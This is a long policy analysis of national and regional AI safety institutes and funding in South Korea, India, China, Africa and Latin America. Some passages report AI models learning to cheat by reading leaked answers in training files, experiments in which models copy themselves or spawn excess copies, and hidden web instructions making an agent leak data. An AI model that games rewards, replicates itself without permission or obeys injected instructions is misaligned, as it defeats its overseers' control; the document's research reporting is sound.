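South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Companies and universities joined a consortium and said what each could contribute. Kim, the institute's director, said it was not a regulator and would make sure safety rules didn't hold companies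 back.

A laboratory like ETRI already has engineers, computers and a payroll, so the institute could start technical work early. For the data-leak test it ran with Singapore, the institute built its own system for running the tasks. In October 2026 it held a first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute, where the Korean researchers presented methods for attacking models that handle images as well as text (春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

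The institute is nevertheless very short of people who can test models. About 30 of its researchers attended a meeting with American officials and scientists in January 2026 on AI and weapons of mass destruction, according to K-AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). But the business newspaper 이데일리 reported in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) that only six people at the institute did technical evaluations in September, or one in five if the total was still about 30.

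The newspaper's headline compares the six with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure is probably the wrong one to use, because Japan's Cabinet Office gives just over 200 as the whole staff of Britain's AISI and counts 90 of them as experts. A like-for-like comparison would be either 30 against 200 for total staff or 6 against 90 for experts. South Korea looks weak in both, but the second is more worrying because a country can't make up for missing evaluators by hiring more policy analysts.

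The institute's quarterly forecast of AI safety seems a poor use of scarce staff. For K-AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), researchers extracted keywords from three months of news stories and ranked them by how closely each was connected to the others. "Regulation" came top. Experts then wrote three future scenarios. This is a reasonable way to find out what journalists are writing about, but it is little help in predicting how AI systems will behave.

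### What the AI Basic Act says about money

South Korea is the only one of the three countries with a law that provides for its institute. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It gives the institute the job of researching and analysing safety risks and cooperating with others on them, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Article 12 is devoted to the institute and remains in the amended version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

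The Act allows public spending on safety research but doesn't require a particular amount, so a future government could obey the law and spend almost nothing on it. In the version parliament passed, Article 12 lets the science minister operate an institute and lets the government cover its costs within the limits of the budget. Article 13 lets the government support research on the safe use of AI, in a chapter mainly about developing the technology and the industry. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise lists research and development among the Act's measures to help AI companies, along with data, industrial clusters and support for start-ups.

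The law still helps the institute somewhat. A minister would find it more awkward to close the institute quietly than to end a grant programme, and a researcher deciding whether to leave a company can expect a job there to still exist in five years. Japan has almost the opposite problem, with a large sum of money but no founding law.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, recommends changing Article 12 so that the institute can test AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings. This is a good idea whether or not one supports ITIF's wider aim of replacing much of the Act's paperwork with measurable results. However, testing systems in hospitals and banks would need many more than six evaluators, and without more staff the new powers would mostly produce a backlog.

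Kim expected the institute's funding to rise sharply in 2026 and planned to spend the money on testing and on partnerships with companies such as Scale AI, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). Eleven months later, 이데일리 reported that the institute's budget and computing power were still far below those of Britain, the United States and Japan. Both reports can be right if the increase started from a very low base.

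Safety also has little prominence among the government's headline priorities. The national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has 12 strategic areas, including computing, talent, industry, culture and defence, but none has safety in its title. The plan mainly aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and a ministry working towards that will usually find it easier to justify a new data centre than a team looking for faults in AI systems.

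### India: grants through universities

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small centre coordinates projects at universities, companies and other organisations. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission and has no law of its own. The cabinet approved this programme in March 2024, and a body under the IT ministry runs it.

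The mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or roughly $1.2 billion (a crore is 10 million). Its section for "safe and trusted AI" gets 0.2% of that, ₹20.46 crore or about $2.4 million, which would pay for only four average grants from Britain's Alignment Project. The section for computing gets more than 200 times as much, and some of the chips it subsidises may also help safety researchers.

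India began awarding grants before its institute existed. IndiaAI invited proposals on subjects such as bias, privacy and auditing, and in October 2024 it announced eight projects. One went to the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi, working with the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. The centre had published a standard in 2023 for rating the fairness of AI systems, and the project produced Nishpaksh, a software tool for applying it. The tool follows the standard's three steps. The auditor first assesses how much harm a biased system could do, then chooses the fairness measures and the limits the system must meet, and finally tests the system against them.

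This project shows the strength of the Indian design. The university supplied the researchers, and a public agency had already asked for the result, so the work had a user from the start. If hospitals and telephone companies adopt the tool, a small grant will have achieved a lot. But checking whether a loan model treats men and women equally is very different from finding out whether a frontier model will deceive its users.

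A second call, in December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals, and IndiaAI chose five in 2025. The success rate was just over 1%, compared with at most 7.5% for the Alignment Project. Three of the five projects were on detecting deepfakes, an understandable priority in India, where fraudsters already commonly use faked voices and videos. Even if the whole five-year allocation went to the 13 projects from both rounds, they would average less than $200,000 each.

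Indian researchers already produce nearly as many AI safety articles as British researchers, by ETO's broad definition, so India has more to gain from additional grants than a country that must first train its researchers.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, gave India a chance to bring other countries' institutes together. Their international network met there and released a document on how to evaluate AI, according to Japan's institute. Members agreed, among other things, that every evaluation needs a clear purpose. The point matters because the agent tests that Singapore led had counted dangerous actions and simple incompetence as the same kind of failure.

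India hosted that meeting although it was not one of the network's ten members. The member list that Japan's institute published in July 2026 includes Kenya and Singapore but still not India. Membership would let Indian researchers help design the joint tests and would probably cost far less than a summit.

### The three designs compared

The table gives the latest figures for each institute. The amounts are budgets and allocations, not actual spending.

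| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA, an agency under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency | ETRI, a state research laboratory | IndiaAI, a body under the IT ministry, with outside partners |
| Legal basis | No founding law | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Part of a programme the cabinet approved |
| Yearly money | ¥380 million ($2.5 million) from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget; ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) set aside in the next one | No published total; far below Japan's, according to 이데일리 | About ₹4 crore ($0.5 million), if spread evenly over five years |
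| Staff | About 30 | About 30 researchers, of whom six do technical evaluations | Researchers work for the partner organisations |
| Own research or grants | Guides, tests and contracts with companies | Its own tests, risk analysis and forecasts | Grants for projects, mostly at universities |

Japan's $59 million in the table comes from a supplementary budget, which provides extra money for a particular year and may not be repeated. The same sum would run the 25-person centre costed earlier for about nine years. If the money is spent quickly, it will mostly pay for contracts, because a specialist won't leave a permanent job for a salary that might end in 18 months. Recognising this problem, the governing party's committee asked for steady operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry. In April the Cabinet Office said only that the idea needed study.

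The Indian government budgeted ₹552 crore for the whole IndiaAI Mission in 2024/25, its first year, and later revised that to ₹173 crore, less than a third. This doesn't prove that the government lost interest, because new programmes often spend slowly while officials write rules and sign contracts. But the announced five-year total is a poor guide to first-year spending, since a fifth of it is about twelve times the revised figure.

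South Korea's design is the best suited to testing models, because the evaluators work in a technical laboratory and can build what they need. The institute has too few evaluators, but this would be fairly cheap to fix. Hiring twenty more at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4 million a year and more than quadruple the number of people doing its most important job. The pay scales of a state laboratory may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

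India's design is the cheapest to expand, since IndiaAI already has a way to choose projects and hundreds of rejected applicants to draw on. It is much less suitable for secret or urgent work. A company is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a dozen universities with different security rules, and professors with teaching duties can't set aside their other work whenever a dangerous model appears. India would need a permanent team at the hub for secret or urgent work, even if the team had only ten people.

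Japan could use India's method for the research its institute doesn't do. If it put ¥1 billion of the ¥8.8 billion into an open call on alignment and interpretability, it could fund about 11 projects of the Alignment Project's average size. Universities and the national laboratories would do the work, so the institute wouldn't have to compete with AI companies for staff, though it would still need a few people qualified to judge the proposals.

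## China: state-backed research and cooperation between rivals

China's official counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of organisations, most of which were already doing similar work. Its members include universities, research institutes, AI laboratories and think tanks. The association first appeared in February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, presented it as a way to combine the country's leading resources and expertise, according to *AI Safety in China #19*.

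The association seems to exist largely for dialogue with foreign institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reported that its website at launch was only in English, gave few details, and described the association as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutions abroad. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence. No budget for the association is public, so outsiders can't tell whether joining it brings an organisation any new money.

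The think tank IAPS had earlier searched public sources for government-linked Chinese bodies doing the same kind of work as the British and American institutes. Its paper *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* covers most of the organisations now in the association. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models and studies their safety. It can therefore examine a model during training, as a company can, but like a company it also has a reason to want its models to look good. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in 2024 with the city government's support, is more specialised. Its director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

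### More papers, but no figure for the money

Concordia AI, the Beijing group that helped run Singapore's meetings, publishes the most useful count of Chinese research. Its July 2026 report found 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two years earlier the average was nearly 15 a month, according to Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 over the same period, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write roughly one paper in ten.

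Output has therefore nearly quadrupled, although a single month is a weak basis for comparison and researchers everywhere are publishing more about AI. ETO, using a broader definition, counted an average of 94 English-language articles a month from China between 2019 and 2024. Concordia's count is more relevant to frontier models, but Concordia also works to bring Chinese and foreign researchers together, so it has some reason to present Chinese research favourably.

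Nobody has a comparable count of the money. The state funds much of the university research, but adding up its grants would not give a clear total for safety. For example, the National Natural Science Foundation has a programme on AI methods that are both explainable and more general. A grant from it might help people understand models, make models more capable, or both. The Communist Party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) called for better AI laws and ethical rules alongside much wider use of AI, but set no amount for safety research.

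Private donations can't easily fill the gap. Chinese charities received gifts worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research. The figures don't show how much went to AI safety. Nick Corvino, a writer cited by EconoTimes, says that China's independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and very few full-time jobs.

Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit that wants to fund work in China to register an office there or file each temporary project through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must receive the money. Since 2023 the country's charity law has also included a statement that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. A researcher who wants to criticise both the government and the AI companies will therefore struggle to find funding. In the United States, by contrast, foundations support several groups that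 criticise both.

### Small teams in large companies

The main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm, according to a rough estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026). The estimate comes from organisers of a Chinese safety community who teach courses to company employees and are seeking donations. If it holds for nine leading developers, they employ 45 to 90 such people in total. The upper figure is about the number of experts at Britain's AISI.

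CMLKevin and Sun want to check the tasks that companies use to train models by trial and error. They say two thirds of the training tasks Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through the files' edit history. A model can learn to look for the answer there instead of solving the problem, and developers end up rewarding it for cheating. Finding such faults is dull work that would improve both safety and the product, but project leaders prefer to have their senior researchers make models more capable.

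In October 2026 the research unit of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten hires would at least double a team of the size that CMLKevin and Sun describe. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has moved to curb the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees growing pressure on Chinese companies to stop treating safety as a minor concern.

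Outsiders can rarely check what the companies do. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of release. The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. They averaged 95 releases each, many of which must have been small variants, and they may have tested models without publishing the results. But unpublished tests don't help a hospital choose a model or a foreign government assess what a Chinese model can do.

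Concordia AI also tests models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had launched a new version of its testing platform in July.

### Can a model copy itself?

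Chinese researchers have paid particular attention to self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself. A system that could do this without permission would be much harder to shut down. Two studies from 2025 examined different aspects of it.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems tools for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Eleven succeeded in at least some trials. One of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on related tasks and judged the risk of self-replication to be minimal.

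The result is less frightening than it sounds, because copying files on a machine that a model already controls is ordinary computer administration. Escaping from a guarded data centre would be far harder. Still, the experiment shows that the copying was not difficult, even for small models in early 2025.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents make too many copies of themselves when nobody has told them to. They gave agents realistic jobs, such as sharing out a changing workload among their copies, and measured how often an agent made more copies than the job needed and how many extra it made. Under pressure, more than half of the 21 models scored above a risk level of 0.5, the team's chosen safety threshold.

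This design is more useful, because an ability matters less if a system never uses it without being told to. However, an agent that starts too many copies to keep a website running may just be bad at estimating demand. The same laboratory's broader *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most models in the safest of three zones for self-replication. The tests differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a minister who read only one would get the wrong impression.

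The Chinese government has been less worried than these researchers about losing control of AI. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to arise soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking. Concordia AI reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was also warning about loss of control.

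### Which work rivals could share

Foreign scientists could learn from these experiments, and Chinese scientists could learn from work done abroad. They already collaborate more than one might expect given the politics. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American papers have no foreign co-author.

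Bucknall and colleagues looked for research that the two governments could support without endangering themselves. For each area, they considered four risks:

- The work could make the most advanced AI systems more powerful everywhere.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could reveal secrets about something else, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

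They applied these criteria to four areas that people had already proposed for cooperation.

| Area | Why sharing might be safe | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about an AI system or its computing power | The check can cover only facts that both sides agree to reveal | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance; inspectors see chips or security systems | Less difficult |
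| Protocols: common rules and good practice | They mostly write down what everyone knows | Governments bend the rules to suit their own industries | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Each side can see some of what the other does with them | The same equipment can serve harmful projects; a partner tampers with it | Harder |
| Evaluations: tests of a model's abilities and safety | Testing seldom makes a model more powerful by itself | The tests reveal ways to get better performance, or secrets about weapons and hacking | Harder |

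Verification suits cooperation between rivals because a check can be very narrow. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. An AI agreement might similarly let inspectors confirm how much compute a training run used without seeing the model. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Chinese and Western scientists have also proposed joint funds for safety research.

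Protocols could include a shared definition of an AI incident, which would let two countries compare their accident records. The political danger is that countries could use a safety standard to help their own companies, as they have often done with international technical standards.

Evaluation is less suited to cooperation between rivals, partly because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built the idea into their products. A partner in a joint test could learn a similar technique. The risk depends on what is being tested. Testing whether models spread false information reveals much less than testing whether they can attack a power station, and testing in several languages requires foreign help anyway.

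The judgements are qualitative, so two sensible officials could apply the same criteria and disagree. Bucknall and colleagues also didn't compare the benefits of the four areas. Two of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety and so has an interest in finding room for cooperation. The biggest omission for a research funder is alignment, which, like interpretability, the paper doesn't assess as a separate area. It does mention that training models on people's ratings makes them both safer and more capable. This capability spillover is a common problem, and it would make such training a poor choice for a joint project. Research on detecting deception might be a better one.

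### Reasons to talk and reasons not to

The same accident could harm both China and the United States. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the software, which got more than a million views on one social network, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Singapore's joint tests of agents had used this kind of attack. A defence that works in one country should also work in the other, and neither loses anything if the other prevents such leaks. GMF's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* names biological threats, accidental escalation and loss of human control as other shared dangers.

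Shared methods would also make each country's claims easier to believe. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a model can't help to build a weapon, American officials need to know what the laboratory tested and how hard it tried to get the model to help. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) proposes a modest aim for official talks, which is that each side should see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for racing ahead recklessly. Pursuing this aim doesn't require much trust at the start.

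The usual objection to joint projects is that useful techniques will leak. This is a good reason to exclude hacking tests and chip designs, but a much weaker one for avoiding research that both sides would publish anyway. Sharing a safety technique may even help the side that shares it. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion with the Soviet Union. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the bombs.

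Security law is a more practical obstacle. American academics may have to check partners against sanctions lists and research topics against export controls. China also introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, though Concordia AI didn't expect them to end the release of open-weight models. Meeting in a third country such as Singapore doesn't remove these restrictions. Scientists can avoid some of them if each team tests its own country's models by a common published method and exchanges only the results, but then neither team can check how carefully the other did the work.

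The word "safety" also means different things to the two governments. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A model might pass a Chinese safety test because it refuses to discuss a massacre, and a foreign partner who helped to improve that test would be helping a censor. The best protection is for the agreement to name a harm that both governments can understand in the same way, such as "instructions for making nerve gas", rather than "content that threatens public order".

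Many Chinese people have the same suspicion about Americans. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post from September 2026 in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI openly and cheaply. When American companies ask everyone to slow down, people like Liu may suspect them of trying to protect their lead. Joint research on a narrow technical problem is easier to defend against that charge than a joint pause.

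In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Neither agreed to slow AI development or announced money for joint research. The channel will be of limited use until the two governments decide what counts as an incident, which is one of the tasks Bucknall and colleagues thought suitable for rivals.

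### The argument over copied models

In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American complaints that Chinese developers were copying models this way continued in 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

The dispute makes joint testing harder because safety testing can look much like copying. Both may involve sending a model thousands of difficult questions and saving all the answers. A company that tries to stop the copying will probably block some honest researchers too, particularly those in China. The problem is worse for a model's written reasoning, which safety researchers want to monitor. This reasoning is also excellent training material for a rival, so companies have a commercial reason to hide it from all outsiders.

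Contact has continued despite the accusations. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 and briefed its staff. By November the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. Such meetings cost little and don't require anyone to hand over a model, which is probably why they continue when closer cooperation doesn't.

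The quarrel also gives both countries a new reason to fund verification. Bucknall and colleagues' examples include methods for checking whether a developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset. A Chinese company could use a reliable method to show that it hadn't trained on Claude's answers, ideally without revealing the rest of its training data. Nobody has a method that both governments would accept, and developing one would be a sensible first joint project. A company that had copied Claude's answers would refuse the test, but an innocent company might also refuse because it wanted to keep its data secret.

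## Africa and Latin America: centres started with outside money

The African programmes with the fullest public records depend on foreign money. The main examples are a university hub in Cape Town and the ILINA Program, which trains young researchers from across the continent. In China, by contrast, the state pays for much of the country's safety research, and the law makes foreign funding difficult.

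### A hub in Cape Town

On 17 September 2025, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) pointed out that Africa had no policy centre or research institute dedicated to AI safety. Eleven days later, the University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, as Julius reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). The university runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research group. Jonathan Shock, an applied mathematician at the university, and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive, lead the hub.

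Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry fund the Cape Town hub through a £58 million programme called AI for Development. Neither IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025) nor the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* gives the hub's share, but grants to two other laboratories in the programme provide a rough guide. The University of Rwanda's laboratory has C$1 million over four years, according to IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Labs*, and another has nearly C$2 million over the same period, according to IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*. If Cape Town's grant is similar, the hub has between about US$180,000 and US$350,000 a year, which is 3–6% of the cost of the 25-person centre at London salaries.

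The hub's research so far is mostly about harm to already disadvantaged people. In one project, researchers hold "learning circles" with community organisations to find out how AI harms women and girls, for example through fake images. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), they were still using the answers to build a classification of these harms and a register of cases. Legislators could use such a register to identify kinds of harm the law has missed, but not to estimate how common they are, because the cases come from groups that agreed to take part.

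In a finished study from another project with the same two funders, the Global Center added questions about AI to a nationally representative survey of South Africans aged 16 and over. About two thirds of the 3,095 people interviewed had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. That makes an opinion poll a poor way to choose research priorities, and it's a good reason to talk to people who have directly experienced a harm, as the hub does.

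The hub's three-year plan, described in UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes*, sets targets of at least six publications, training for 20 researchers from seven countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in two countries. The policy target would mean more if it named something an outsider could check, such as a regulator adopting one of the hub's tests. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* also lists research places for 15 honours students (in their fourth year of university), four master's students and one doctoral student. Training one doctoral student will do very little to ease Africa's shortage of experienced supervisors.

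Computing may be less of a problem, because the British and Canadian programme is also paying for a cluster of AI chips at the University of Cape Town, announced in *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). The university planned to have it running by March 2027, with about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare their jobs offline and send them when the connection returns. The cluster is for AI research in general, but a safety student could use it to study open-weight models without paying commercial prices.

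### Fellowships and volunteers

ILINA began around 2022. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The ILINA Program (2024) described a research fellowship and a 12-week undergraduate seminar held in Nairobi and online.

The fellowship's questions are very different from the hub's. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* (2025) asks how existing laws could help prevent an AI catastrophe, how to stop advanced AI from contributing to large biological attacks, and what poorer countries can do to influence AI development. It also asks how to make their governments "more concerned about the existential risks". This last question assumes that they should be, so it is as much a campaign goal as a research question. The 2026 fellowship, advertised in *Junior Research Fellowship*,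 also has a technical track.

ILINA's money comes from donors who worry about catastrophes. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students across English-speaking Africa. The grant page doesn't name ILINA, but the description fits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) included $369,000 for ILINA from Jaan Tallinn, about 1% of that round and slightly more than the Singapore AI Safety Hub got. ILINA also sought money to pay each fellow $12,000, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. At that rate, $369,000 would pay about 30 fellows if ILINA spent nothing on staff or travel.

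Some former participants have gone on to other fellowships, including one at GovAI, a British research group. ILINA doesn't say how many, so it's impossible to tell whether these results are typical. In its appeal on Manifund, ILINA counts places on top fellowships and jobs at leading AI governance organisations as successes. Most of those organisations are in Britain or the United States. Such placements may be excellent for the fellows and the field, but they could leave Nairobi with no more senior researchers than before. ILINA could show whether this is happening by publishing where each fellow was working two years after the programme.

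Other African programmes have no trouble finding applicants. AI Safety South Africa, a local group, ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town that ended in April 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. More than 1,000 people from Africa and beyond applied, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the programme had ten fellows.

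An East African volunteer group with much less money has had a harder time. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* says the group trained 40 people from six countries, 22 of whom completed the course. Some then proposed promising projects, but the projects are on hold for lack of funding. The group was asking for money partly to reduce burnout among its volunteers. East Africa probably needs a few paid jobs for graduates more than it needs another introductory course.

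### Latin America

Little public information exists on the budgets, staff and results of Latin America's training groups, so none of them can be judged as closely as the Cape Town hub.

The best-documented recent step is the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that it began in February 2026 at the summit in New Delhi. Its 15 founding members include ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute for technology and society, and Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group with roots in Chile. The Global Center on AI Governance, another member, says the network will collect evidence of harm through assessments led by local communities and compare the results across regions. ITS Rio and Derechos Digitales are mainly policy organisations, so the network doesn't replace a laboratory that can examine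 models.

Testing models in neglected languages is a weaker reason for a centre in Latin America than in Africa. AI companies serve Spanish and Portuguese better than most languages, though they serve Quechua and Guaraní less well. The stronger reasons are local law and the number of good scientists who can't or won't move abroad. A public university in São Paulo or Buenos Aires could start with a programme the size of Cape Town's.

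### What Kenya gets from the network of institutes

Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes, and it joined without having an institute. A visit to Britain by Kenyan policymakers in June 2024 led to a recommendation that Kenya set up an institute on the British model, according to the African Centre for Technology Studies' *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund*. British aid then paid for a small fund for joint projects, launched that September. A year later, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found that no African country had a dedicated institute.

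Membership has still been useful to Kenya. The joint tests that Singapore led covered Kiswahili, and Kenyan officials could choose fraud tasks that mattered to them without running the models. Kenya's visible commitment is writing and checking tasks. The network relies on voluntary cooperation, so membership doesn't require the government to spend a set amount on research.

Kenya gets a lot for little from this arrangement, but the benefits may not last. Without a permanent team, Kenya can lose what officials learn from a joint test when they change jobs. It is also unclear who in Nairobi would act on a bad result. The central bank would be a sensible choice for the fraud tests, since so many Kenyans keep and send money by phone.

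None of the programmes described here names an African or Latin American government as a direct funder. South Africa contributes indirectly, because the University of Cape Town is public and a state research council ran the survey on attitudes to AI. According to Research ICT Africa, only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. *Toward an African Agenda* found meaningful activity in just five countries: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. A paragraph in a national strategy can count as activity, so presumably even fewer governments pay researchers.

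### Whether the funders set the agenda

Each programme's research reflects its funders' priorities. Aid money must mainly serve the development and welfare of poorer countries, and the Cape Town hub it funds works on disinformation, surveillance and violence against women. Tallinn's fund aims to help humanity survive, and ILINA, which it supports, studies catastrophic risks. The link was most explicit in the Cape Town fellowship, whose fellows were to work on topics in line with the Cooperative AI Foundation's research objectives unless another donor sponsored them to study something else.

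The researchers at these centres appear to have found funders who already agreed with them, rather than adopting the funders' views. Samuel Segun of the Global Center led the work on *Toward an African Agenda* before the hub's grant began, and the hub's priorities closely follow that paper. ILINA's $369,000 was for general support, so ILINA chooses its own projects. Abungu's research covers discrimination by algorithms as well as liability for highly capable AI.

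If foreign donors support only researchers who share their interests, they still decide which questions Africans study, even when no researcher changes a proposal to suit them. A scientist in Accra who wanted to work on interpretability, for example, would not fit well with either the aid programme or ILINA's 2025 questions.

African critics have mostly objected to the international meetings. Chinasa Okolo, the keynote speaker at the Cape Town launch, asked how many African voices were shaping the agendas of the AI summits. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) welcomed the wider participation in New Delhi but questioned what 88 signatures on a declaration would mean for governance led by the Global South.

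The Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, has proposed a $200 million fund for African expertise in AI governance and a research consortium led by African scientists, according to iAfrica (2026). It made the proposals in a report produced with a French state development bank. Working with a foreign funder is consistent with calling for African leadership, because putting an African scientist in charge of the research question is a realistic condition for a foreign grant. Refusing foreign money would at present mean having very little research.

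Company money deserves more suspicion. The Global Center's partners include Meta and Google, and its work with Google included training for African data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy. Google sells cloud services to the same governments, so a regulator would have good reason to want advice from someone else, even if Google's was excellent.

Foreign money can also stop for reasons unrelated to the research. Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and the hub's plan ends in 2028. A student who started a doctorate when the hub opened could still be writing it then. If the South African government guaranteed even two or three permanent posts, the hub would be much more likely to survive the end of the grant.

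### Present harms or loss of control

Okolo argues that mainstream AI safety has often excluded the experience of people in the Global South, and wants more testing in African languages. Shock considers existential risks important but thinks researchers have paid far less attention to AI's effects on peace and security in African societies. In Latin America, ITS Rio and Derechos Digitales have joined a network with a similar emphasis on the harm AI is doing now.

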